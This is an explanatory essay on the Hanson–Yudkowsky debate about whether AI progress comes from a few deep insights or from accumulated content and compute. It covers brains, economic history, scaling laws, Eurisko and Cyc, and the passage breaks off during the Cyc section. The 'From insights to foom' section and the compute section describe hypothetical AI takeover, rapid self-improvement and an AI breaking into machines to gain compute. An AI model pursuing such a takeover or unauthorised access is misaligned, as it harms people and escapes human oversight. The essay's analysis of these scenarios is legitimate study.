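# Few deep insights or accumulated content and compute: what has driven AI progress

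## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an argument between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), about how machines will come to match and then overtake human minds. It ran from June to December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared, and resumed in person in June 2011. Most people remember it as a quarrel about "foom", the debaters' word for a fast, local rise of one AI system far above everything else, but that quarrel rested on a more general disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mainly architecture, the general design by which a system learns and thinks, and he expected this to come from a small number of deep insights. Hanson thought it was mainly content, meaning the facts, skills, routines and strategies a mind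 has taken in, along with the computing power to use them.

Hanson had worked as an AI researcher for nine years. Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on making advanced AI safe. MIRI later published the blog posts, with a transcript of the 2011 live debate, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The live debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, was on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, with twenty fewer people taking a side. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, made little of the win, since contrarians usually win such debates.

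Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expected its impact to be almost unprecedented. Both accepted that programmers might build it by hand, from a few big insights and many small ones. The largest disagreement Hanson could find was over the probability that a single hand-built system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Even so, he said at Jane Street that somebody should be working on the possibility, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

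### Ten insights, or a city's worth of detail

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. His standard example was calculus, because someone who knows it can apply the same method to each new problem about motion instead of looking for a new trick. Hanson accepted the definition and added that insights differ enormously in scope. He guessed that they follow something like a power law, with many narrow insights and very few broad ones.

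In a list of his positions from December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. His model example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached, so that evidence about one thing changes the estimates for the things connected to it. He saw intelligence as the ability to learn lots of things, with knowing them coming afterwards. He thought a well-designed mind would still need content, but would need less sensory data and fewer computing operations than a human does, so that a few programmer-teachers and later a large pool of electronic data would be enough.

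At Jane Street, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten such insights were still missing, each the size of Judea Pearl's insight into the nature of causality. He had read *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* and Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, and asked how many more insights of that size would close the gap between what the field understood and what it did not. "Definitely not one. Not a thousand," he said, and probably not a hundred either. He called this one of his more intuitive judgements and hard to quantify. It seems right to treat it as an informed guess, and the range he left open runs from two to nearly a hundred.

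Yudkowsky counted ten discoveries between the science of the day and a working general intelligence. A few minutes later he gave a lower figure for a different question, how many advantages a finished machine would need to pull away from everyone else. Hanson had said that for a machine in a basement to overtake the whole world, a lot of really powerful architectural improvements would have to be within easy reach. Yudkowsky doubted this, saying "it seems more like you just need one or two." He was thinking of how humans pulled away from other animals. He never reconciled the two figures himself, and towards the end of the evening he imagined one group with five insights of its own while industry published "the other ten insights or whatever", so the exact number should not be given much weight. He was sure of the order of magnitude, and that each item was large.

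Hanson thought a mind was like a city. In a February 2010 post, he noted that one analysis had valued the land around New York, excluding buildings, at $5.5 trillion in 2002. People pay that much because of the other people they expect to meet there. The city's organisation dates from the time of horses and typewriters, and no one understands at a deep level why it works so well. Hanson then imagined theorists who discover a deep mathematics of cities, build the perfect city, collect trillions from the people who move there and use the money to conquer the world. He wrote that we don't worry about this because making a city work is mostly a matter of getting many details right. He said the same of minds, which he described as vast structures of interdependent parts that improve best gradually.

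At Jane Street, Hanson imagined building a new city in the desert, with better roads, subways and pipes than New York's, and inviting everybody to move there. He predicted that few would come, because New York already has the people and all the specific things they do. He thought that architecture matters for a city, but not very much, and that a mind likewise owes its power to having a lot of good stuff in it. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is less like a city than like a car, which is a machine with a design and a function. Neither comparison proves anything, since each man picked an object that already has the property he attributes to minds. But the comparisons do show what is at stake, which is whether a better-designed mind would outperform others immediately, as a better car does, or would first have to accumulate content, as a new city has to attract people.

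Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew the line between content and architecture in different places. Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. Yudkowsky asked him whether a human baby wasn't a case of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies are also born with a lot of information about which patterns to look for, which he counted as content. In 2011 he went further and said that if what Yudkowsky called architecture came in a million little pieces, he would call it content. That usage makes part of his thesis true by definition. A thousand small improvements to the way a system learns would all count as content, though the engineers who made them might describe them as changes to its design.

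### From insights to foom

Both men cared about the number and size of the missing insights because a large one might let a small group outcompete the rest of the world. Hanson himself described how this could happen in *Debating Yudkowsky*. In this scenario, many powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered, and ordinary humans can't use them because that would require restructuring their brains. A research team finds one and builds an AI around it. The AI then looks for more insights, and does so more efficiently than all the other teams who share their results combined. Each time it finds one, it restructures itself and gets better at searching. Eventually it is so good at thinking in general that it can outcompete the rest of the world at learning specific, useful knowledge. After a few weeks, a machine that started out knowing almost nothing knows more than everyone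 else combined.

Hanson did not count the raw speed of silicon or software's ability to edit itself as insights in this argument, because every competing team has them too.

Hanson asked his readers to picture a large community of AI developers with real customers, who mostly follow common standards and share what they build. Their systems improve by accumulating content rather than through deep insights, at a rate that depends on how much content they already have, and architecture has only a minor influence. The whole sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead, since the others hold most of what it needs. The same applies to computing power, because a team in a basement has to get its machines from the outside economy.

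He also did a rough sum. Twenty deep insights, each of which makes a system twice as effective, multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought this nowhere near enough. The world has something like ten billion people, he reasoned, so a machine able to overpower them all must be some ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more capable than one person, and it would start out far below one person. He guessed at more than twenty orders of magnitude in total, or around sixty doublings. (Sixty doublings actually come to about eighteen orders of magnitude, but nothing hangs on the difference.)

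Yudkowsky did not accept Hanson's target. He supposed that an AI would reach a critical point after some years of work, and that a further improvement of two to six orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred to a million) would then give it nanotechnology, the ability to build machinery at the scale of molecules. More growth would follow from that. The same twenty insights that Hanson thought far too few would reach the top of Yudkowsky's range, and seven would reach the bottom. It isn't clear that they were measuring the same thing, because Hanson meant total capacity to get things done, something like economic output, while Yudkowsky spoke only of improvement. Much of the disagreement about foom is therefore about how much each insight multiplies a system's power and how much multiplication a takeover would require, rather than how many insights there are.

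### Three questions in one

Yudkowsky noticed that the debate kept shifting between different questions. In December 2008 he told Hanson that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anybody would find them in reasonable time, and how large a group it would take. At Jane Street he complained that Hanson was switching between saying that no great leap in ability is possible and saying that the world will make it together. He wanted to ask "Does that potential exist?" before asking whether it was centralised.

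It helps to go one step further and split the dispute in three:

- How many deep insights does it take to build a general intelligence?
- How much of the finished system's ability do those insights explain, compared with its content and its computing power?
- Can one team keep them to itself?

Whether insights are necessary, how much of a system's ability they explain, and whether one project pulls far ahead are separate questions. Ten insights might be indispensable and still explain little of what a system can do. Insights might instead explain nearly everything, but if their discoverers publish them within a month, all the laboratories advance together and there is no local "foom", in which one project rapidly outpaces the rest. Hanson could also be right that accumulated content matters more than insights, and one rich company could still gather more of it than anyone else.

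The link between few insights and a big lead is less firm than either Hanson or Yudkowsky made it sound. A member of the Jane Street audience observed that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast database of interlinked knowledge. Hanson replied that when there are many insights, each team has some that the others lack, so their advantages roughly cancel, but when only one thing matters, one team is likely to have it at some point while the others don't. Both points seem sound. The first is about how long a lead would last, and the second is about how large it would be in the meantime.

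### Computing power as a third factor

In his 2011 summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that future superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computational resources, with new architecture adding little. He also claimed that most successes in AI have come when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously.

Yudkowsky thought the world already had plenty of computing power. In a December 2008 comment, he suggested that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even on one from 1996. His reason was that evolution had designed the brain badly. He called this suggestion "a very rough eyeball estimate" and said there were no real numbers behind it.

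Others did have rough estimates of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky was disputing a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose figure for the human brain was 10¹³ operations a second, according to Yudkowsky's later essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. An estimate quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* is ten times higher, at 100 trillion instructions a second. It is scaled up from the 0.02 gram of processing circuitry in the retina to the whole brain, which weighs about 75,000 times as much. By that estimate, a personal computer of 2008 roughly matched a guppy's brain, and a typical one would have needed at least 10,000 times more power to perform like a human brain. The Foresight author considers the estimate a reasonable upper bound, partly because the retina is probably highly optimised for its job.

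Compared with that figure, Yudkowsky's guess implies that better design could make up for having 10,000 times less computing power. Nobody has run a human-level mind on a desktop of that age, so the guess remains unsupported. This does not refute him, because he was guessing at what a good design would make possible, not at what programmers then knew how to do.

The guess still matters because it affects how much money a project would need. If the hardware for a human-level mind was already on people's desks in 2008, then only ideas were missing, and a small group with little money might supply them. Yudkowsky said as much at Jane Street, where he described progress as a matter of good methods and well-chosen people, and rejected throwing "warm computers" at the problem. He thought compute would play a role later, when an AI that was already improving itself might rent a great many machines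 or break into them. Ten thousand times the computing power might then speed up its progress only tenfold, which he thought would still be quite a speed-up. With a stupid algorithm, he expected even an enormous increase in computing power to help very little.

### Neural networks, training and scaling laws

Neither man was betting on neural networks, which now dominate the field. Yudkowsky recalled telling a stranger who asked whether he was using them, "I think emphatically not"; he thought that not knowing how your AI works is a defect in your position and gives you no reason to expect success. Hanson expected brain emulations, computer models made by scanning real human brains, to come first. Scott Alexander, who read the exchange as it happened, remarks in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has advanced a lot faster than brain uploading, which makes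 Hanson's scenario look less relevant than it did. Others, chiefly the AI researcher Paul Christiano, have since taken up Hanson's side of the argument about speed. The older question about architecture and content remains open, but most of the evidence on it now comes from neural networks, and understanding that evidence requires a few terms.

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes the output on. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large language model has many billions of them. A network's architecture is how its units connect and what each layer does, which the designers decide in advance.

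Training sets the parameters. They begin as random numbers, so the network's first outputs are nonsense. The training program gives the network a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts the parameters in that direction. It then repeats this with many more batches. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the next token, a piece of text about the size of a word or part of a word. The first and usually longest round of training is called pretraining. What the network learns is stored in its parameters, and most of it would count as content in Hanson's sense.

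In 2008, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by just feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired architecture. Pretraining looks a good deal like that. But the raw data are an enormous amount of human-written text, and Hanson said in the same exchange that any AI would have to find a way to inherit big chunks of what humans already know. Pretraining can therefore be read as support for Yudkowsky, because of the network, or for Hanson, because of the text.

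Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The usual formula averages −ln *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model scores 0.69 on a token it gave a probability of one half, and 4.61 on a token it gave one in a hundred. A perfect predictor would score zero, but no model can reach that because people do not write predictably enough.

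Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication or one addition. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, with two used to produce the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a small model with a billion parameters on twenty billion tokens would thus take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

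A scaling law connects the two measurements. When researchers train a series of ever larger models of one design, on ever more text, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve that they can write as

L = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where *C* is the compute, L₀ is the floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the results. It is an observed regularity, with no guarantee that it continues. The exponent *b* is usually small. If it were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the loss that remained above the floor, and the next 11% would cost ten times as much again.

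If a new architecture lowers *a* in such a curve and leaves *b* unchanged, it improves results as much as multiplying compute by a fixed factor would, at any model size. If it raises *b*, the curve gets steeper and the advantage grows with scale, so an idea that barely helps in a small experiment can help a great deal in a large one. Researchers can tell these cases apart by training the old and new designs at several sizes and comparing the curves.

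## Arguments from brains, evolution and economic history

In 2008 nobody had scaling curves for language models, so Hanson and Yudkowsky argued from how brains had become intelligent and how economies had sped up. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his write-up of their Jane Street debate, Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights remained undiscovered, answered each one, and added five reasons of his own for thinking such insights are rare. Researchers now know more about several of the facts behind these reasons.

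### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their lines split only about five million years ago. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of the Jane Street evening debating what this implies. Yudkowsky thought five million years was too short for evolution to build significant new machinery, and said that brain scans show almost exactly the same areas in both species, with some of them larger in humans. Chimpanzees have some content that humans lack, such as the skill of drawing ants out of an anthill with a stick, but this does not put them ahead in any science. He concluded that a slight difference in architecture had let humans outcompete animals that had been accumulating adaptations for millions of years longer.

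Hanson credited culture. He said language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wide ranges gave humans more use for it. He added that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so a species just below that threshold gets almost nothing from it. He said chimpanzees do no work in human society because people have never domesticated them. By his account, a chimpanzee will do a task for a couple of hours, but some time in the next week it will go crazy and smash everything. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson did not answer directly, saying instead that laboratories have many roles that don't require much intelligence.

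Yudkowsky's best evidence was Kanzi, a bonobo (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) who grew up among researchers. They were trying to teach Kanzi's mother, and the infant learned by watching. He learned a great deal for an ape, but he did not go on to do science. Kanzi was surrounded by human culture and could absorb only a little of it, so culture can't fully explain human abilities, and something about the human brain matters too.

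Humans may be more intelligent than chimpanzees simply because their brains are about three times as large. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the neurons in many species' brains by dissolving the tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In most mammals, neurons grow larger as brains do, but AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* notes, citing her work, that primates are the exception. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about forty times as much, while a primate brain weighs only about thirteen times as much. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain therefore has more than three times as many cortical neurons as the 76-gram brain of a capybara, a large rodent.

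The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect of a primate brain of its weight. Great apes are the outliers among primates, with smaller brains than their body size would predict. *Neurons all the way down* (2018), a short account of Herculano-Houzel's ideas, attributes this to diets too low in calories to support a larger brain.

This weakens the case for a special human architecture, because much of the difference could come from more computing power, in the form of more ordinary primate neurons. It doesn't rule out such an architecture, since neuron counts don't measure how neurons are connected. The way early primates evolved to add neurons efficiently may also count as something like a deep insight, but chimpanzees inherited it too, so it doesn't explain how humans differ from them.

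Neuron counts can't fully explain human intelligence either. An African elephant has far more neurons than a human, though most are in the cerebellum and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. Other researchers have counted many more neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale than in the human cortex. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, suggested that intelligence is less useful to animals that can do less with it. He said the correlation between IQ and success at work may be above 0.6 for scientists or doctors and nearer 0.2 for simple repetitive labour, and is presumably much lower still in a species without hands. This fits Hanson's remark about free hands, and would explain why evolution has not pushed every large-brained animal in the same direction.

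The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has since made the fullest case for culture, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He draws partly on a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far ahead at learning from others. Henrich also tells of explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. Robert Burke and William Wills had fully human brains but lacked the local people's accumulated knowledge, and they died in the Australian interior in 1861 partly because they ate a local fern without knowing how to prepare it properly.

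Henrich describes a feedback loop in which larger brains make better social learners, better learners build up more know-how, and more know-how makes a still larger brain worth having. Most species never enter the loop, because a brain built for learning from others needs a lot of energy and there is little to learn until others have accumulated some know-how. Henrich's account is close to Hanson's threshold but gives more detail about why the threshold is hard to cross.

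The chimpanzee comparison can't separate architecture from size and culture, because all three differ at once. Humans have more neurons, a longer childhood, probably some new wiring for language, and thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge. To isolate architecture, researchers would have to enlarge a chimpanzee brain to human size without changing its design, raise the animal among people, and see which human abilities it still lacked. Kanzi, a bonobo, was raised among people but didn't have a human-sized brain, while the explorers Burke and Wills did but hadn't grown up learning how to survive in the Australian interior. Both cases suggest that the factors multiply each other's effects, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them.

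In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (November 2008), Yudkowsky himself attributed the gap to "a whole bag of design improvements" rather than one insight. He guessed that better modelling of other minds led to better self-modelling, which led to language, politics and selection for wit. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) describe a trend among comparative researchers towards narrowing what is considered uniquely human, including one group that reduced the uniquely human part of language to a single component. If one component did open the way to language, it was an extremely valuable architectural change. Hanson said at Jane Street that even if some architectural feature had finally enabled culture, the question was how many more features like it there were.

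Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, gives a reason to expect no similar threshold for AI. He argues that humans pulled ahead through symbolic language and cumulative technology, and that first acquiring these is a step that cannot be repeated. An AI would start with the whole of human culture available to it, as would its competitors. That seems right about this step, but it doesn't rule out some other threshold that no animal has yet crossed, and one past example is too few to show how common thresholds are.

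### The size of the genome

Yudkowsky also argued from how little information human DNA contains. The genome has about three billion letters, and each is one of four possible letters, so it carries two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. He said that at least 90% of this was almost certainly junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, including the brain. The map he used divides the cortex into 52 major areas on each side, and he thought the brain was simpler than Windows Vista, Microsoft's 2007 operating system. He reasoned that something built from so little information was unlikely to depend on a thousand deep mathematical insights.

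The argument does limit how detailed the inborn design can be. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and the genome's 750 megabytes come to about one bit for every 16,000 of them, so the genome cannot specify the strength of each connection. It has to contain rules for growing and adjusting connections. Similarly, a programmer can describe a neural network's architecture in a few pages of code and leave training to set billions of parameters.

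But the size of the genome limits only the rules, not what the brain learns from outside. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a critique of Yudkowsky's remarks, mentions a neuron that, in researchers' tests, responded only to pictures of the actress Halle Berry or to her written name. No genome could contain that information, and an adult has learned to recognise a great many people. An engineer who had all the brain's learning rules would therefore still have to supply a lifetime's worth of content, or find rules that needed less of it, as Yudkowsky hoped to.

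A limit on a design's length doesn't determine how many ideas it contains. At 50 characters a line, 75 megabytes is 1.5 million lines of code. A program that long could implement ten deep principles very thoroughly, or tens of thousands of unrelated tricks. It could also be very hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

The critique makes a case for the tricks. Damage to one part of the brain can remove the ability to produce speech and leave comprehension intact, while damage to another leaves a patient speaking fluent, grammatical nonsense. One patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks could describe a glove as a continuous surface with "five outpouchings" and still not recognise what it was. Tasks that feel effortless turn out to need specialised regions, and the critique argues that each probably has complicated wiring of its own. Later brain maps point the same way,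 with one from 2016 dividing each side of the cortex into 180 areas. (The critique also objects to an inference that Yudkowsky did not make. It quotes him from a transcript that lost a negation, so that he appears to say the brain probably does involve a thousand deep insights.)

However, a brain could have many specialised parts even if a designer would need only a few ideas. In a 2008 parable by Yudkowsky, some creatures evolve the ability to add five to things, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until they can do nearly every sum they meet and evolving general addition would no longer give them an advantage. Their brains would contain a large collection of special cases, all of which a single insight could replace. Hanson doubted that animal intelligence is like that. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that an insect's intelligence lies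 largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings, and that AI researchers couldn't yet reproduce it even with as much hardware as an insect has. The size of the genome is consistent with both views.

### The common factor and human mistakes

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a common factor, which IQ tests try to measure. Yudkowsky took it as a sign of a general ability to think. Hanson suggested other possible causes. People who are good at different things may tend to marry each other, so that their children inherit both abilities together. Skill at one task may help with another, or brains may differ in some general chemical resource, as cars might differ in the quality of their fuel.

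Yudkowsky's account of evolution supports Hanson here. He pointed out at Jane Street that a sexually reproducing species can't have complex machinery in only half its members. If a mechanism needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only about one individual in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) will have all ten. Everyone without brain damage or a genetic defect therefore has the same machinery, so clever people don't owe their cleverness to an architectural feature that others lack, as Hanson wrote. The common factor may still show that many tasks draw on the same machinery, but it can't show how many insights went into building that machinery.

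Human errors are better evidence that something superior to the brain is possible. Yudkowsky's example was the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show 4, 7, A and K, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an even number on one side has a vowel on the other. The right choices are the 4 and the K, since only an even number paired with a consonant can break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing the A. Yudkowsky argued that a brain with billions of neurons that fails at this must be badly designed.

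Hanson replied that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resource use, and that it isn't clear people suffer much from their biases in the choices they typically face. Psychologists have found some support for this. For example, most people choose correctly when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be old enough. Hanson expected future minds to make fewer mistakes because computing would be cheaper, which he hardly considered a new architectural insight. The errors show that it is possible to do better than humans, but not whether that would take one idea, a thousand ideas or more hardware.

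### Large and small innovations

Hanson's main argument came from economics. He wrote that, according to studies of innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with wide scope are rarer, and they usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence has about the widest scope there is, since it covers all mental tasks, so he expected single ideas that improve all of it to be very rare.

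Hanson's favourite case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because such tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, because a mouse does not improve its user's brain the way a larger prefrontal cortex would.

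Economists have evidence on both sides. Samuel Hollander, who studied DuPont's rayon factories in the 1960s, found that minor technical changes accounted for most of the fall in costs. But in 2000 Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight sets of data on inventions and found that the most valuable tenth accounted for between 48% and 93% of the returns, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most value lies in small innovations. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because Hollander followed one product through years of minor changes, while data on patents and commercial inventions leave out most such changes because people don't patent them.

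Yudkowsky offered science as a counterexample, since it is a general method that allowed progress in many fields. Hanson answered that science needed enough people communicating with each other, that people had probably tried similar things before on too small a scale, and that no brain had to change. He gave no examples of the earlier attempts. It is true that no brain had to change, but this also means that an idea can have enormous scope without new hardware.

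A decade after the debate, Hanson proposed a test in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*. If progress in AI comes in unusually large lumps, a few papers in the field should collect an unusually large share of the citations. He cited research showing that after dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most disciplines follow nearly the same curve, and he expected machine learning to do so too. He soon added that the test might be flawed, because scientists may cite papers according to how they rank within their field, in which case the curve would look the same however unequal the advances were. One of his readers objected that contributions can all be small and still produce a sudden jump when the last one arrives. Many improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and each on its own added nothing to the explosive yield, which then went from zero to 22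 kilotons.

Both debaters also appealed to the habits of AI researchers. Yudkowsky noted that the people trying to build general intelligence concentrate on architecture. Hanson replied that they are a small minority, that most AI researchers collect small insights, and that older researchers see nearly every new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. Yudkowsky had little respect for seniority in AI, which he said people often earn by having failed to build it for the longest time. Even if the older researchers are right, a new arrangement of familiar parts can work far better than the old one.

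### Farming, industry and the first movers

Hanson compared the arrival of intelligent machines to the three largest changes he could find in history: the appearance of humans, the beginning of farming and the beginning of industry. He said growth became a hundred or more times faster after each one. But he argued in *Outside View of Singularity* that those who went first gained a smaller lead each time. Humans displaced their rivals completely, because other species could neither copy them nor trade with them. He attributed the spread of farming about equally to early farmers who moved outward and to locals who copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but did not come to dominate the world.

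Ancient DNA has since made the spread of farming look less even in some places. The first farmers of central Europe descended mostly from Anatolian migrants, with little ancestry from local hunter-gatherers. But in the Near East, neighbouring populations took up farming while remaining genetically distinct, and people in other regions invented it independently. Hanson's general point still holds, because no single group of farmers came to control the farming world.

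These cases are mainly evidence about whether a leader can keep an advantage, but Hanson also drew a conclusion about insights. He wrote that the first humans could not immediately support a larger population; their population only began to grow faster. He inferred that whatever changed in their brains must mainly have helped them spread innovations. But a brain that was simply better at inventing would have left much the same record, because inventions also take time to accumulate.

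Hanson also makes his largest concession when discussing this history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that most innovations leave the growth rate unchanged, but that "a few exceedingly rare innovations" suddenly change everything. He thought the innovations behind farming and industry were far more potent than fire, writing or computers.

### What a power law concedes

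Hanson's guess that insights follow something like a power law allows for such cases. In the simplest power law, the fraction of insights larger than a size *x* is proportional to x^(−α), where a higher α makes large ones rarer. When α is above 1, the largest fraction *p* of all insights holds a share of the total value equal to

p^(1 − 1/α)

If there are a thousand insights into intelligence, the ten largest correspond to *p* = 0.01. If α is 3, those ten hold about 5% of the value, and Hanson is right that the small ones matter far more. If α is 1.5 they hold 22%, and if it is 1.1 they hold 66%, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed. Both men's views are therefore compatible with there being many small insights and few large ones. Which view is right depends on the exponent, and neither man estimated it.

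Scherer and Harhoff's figures give a rough idea of how concentrated value is among inventions in general. If the top tenth of inventions holds between 48% and 93% of the value and a power law applies, then α is between about 1.03 and 1.5, and the top hundredth holds between 23% and 86%. A curve with fewer extreme cases often fits real data on inventions at least as well, and counting all the unpatented tinkering would lower these shares. The range is wide enough to include both men's positions, and insights into intelligence may not follow the same curve as patents.

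Hanson added that insights of large scope offer a permanent advantage, while those of small scope are useful only as long as their particular problems remain relevant. This supports Yudkowsky's position over long periods. Calculus, for example, is still in use more than three centuries after Newton.

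## Systems built on one view or the other: Eurisko, Cyc, AlphaGo Zero and GPT

Particular AI systems offer more direct evidence than biology and economic history, which leave open how much of AI's progress comes from a few large insights. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over three of these systems, Eurisko, Cyc and AlphaGo Zero, and Yudkowsky has since argued that a fourth, GPT-3, supports his view. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat created Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules, and later Cyc, for which he employed people to enter common-sense knowledge.

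### Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of the Automated Mathematician, or AM, which Lenat wrote for his 1976 PhD thesis. According to *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 history of Lenat's work, AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for how worthwhile it looked, and always did the highest-scoring one. One heuristic was to look for a looser version of any condition that is rarely met. For example, two sets seldom have exactly the same members, so a looser condition is that they have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

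AM reportedly rediscovered the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It then stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat worked out that each interesting discovery depended on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The two figures cancel, so 300 heuristics yield roughly 300 discoveries. AM could not create new heuristics, and when Lenat added some by hand, it made a few more discoveries and stopped again.

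Lenat built Eurisko to try to remove that limit. AM's changes to mathematical functions had often produced other interesting functions, but the same changes nearly always turned a good heuristic into nonsense. Lenat therefore designed a new programming language in which heuristics were easier to modify, so that some heuristics could work on others. Each heuristic had a score for its worth and a record of its creator, which at the start was always Lenat. When a heuristic did well, its creator's score went up too.

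The program became famous through a tournament of the space war game Traveller, which Lenat entered in July 1981. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Most players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, and 75 of these were slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missiles. By Liu's account, a round of combat destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and five of the opponent's. At that rate the opponent would have no ships left after four rounds, while Eurisko would still have more than a third of its fleet. Most opponents resigned within minutes, and Lenat won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again.

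Eurisko itself found one of the most useful heuristics, that the best fleet design is usually almost, but not quite, as extreme as the rules allow. It also reused a heuristic favoring symmetry from its work on computer chips. But Lenat checked the program every morning, deleting heuristics he thought bad and adding others, and he credited the Traveller win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. He never published the code, so other researchers could not find out which parts mattered.

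Two critics complained that Lenat's thesis on AM left too much vague. In 1984, he and a colleague, John Seely Brown, acknowledged that the code for simple-looking terms such as "similar to" and "not often" contained a large amount of knowledge about how to explore elementary mathematics. Some of AM's apparent ability to make discoveries therefore came from content that Lenat had put in without noticing.

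Eurisko also stopped making progress eventually. Its heuristics for finding heuristics were exhausted after a dozen or so uses. Lenat concluded that 100 heuristics might lead to 1,000 discoveries, and 100 heuristics about heuristics to perhaps 10,000, but that adding levels would never make the process open-ended. He thought people avoid this limit because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of common sense. A doctor who knows something about warfare, for instance, might think of encircling an infection with antibiotics. A program would need a similar stock before it could keep learning on its own.

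Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He thought it had lacked insight. Hanson replied that anyone who admired the program that much should take seriously the lesson its creator, Douglas Lenat, drew from it. Lenat had concluded that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

Eurisko's failure doesn't show that missing facts were the problem, though Lenat's view that they were deserves weight because he knew the program better than anyone. The program also had no good general method for acquiring facts. It could run simulations and recombine what Lenat had typed in, but it couldn't read a book. A system like that will stall whether it lacks knowledge or a way to get it, and Lenat chose to work on the lack of knowledge.

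### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer the common sense that Eurisko lacked. His staff wrote facts and rules in formal logic, and a program called an inference engine combined them to derive conclusions. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls this a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised in concept.

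Instead of entering "no mouse is a moose" and a hundred million similar statements, Cyc's staff could enter 10,000 rules of biological classification and one more rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to include the other. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning for itself once it had enough facts and rules, by reading ordinary text and carrying out experiments.

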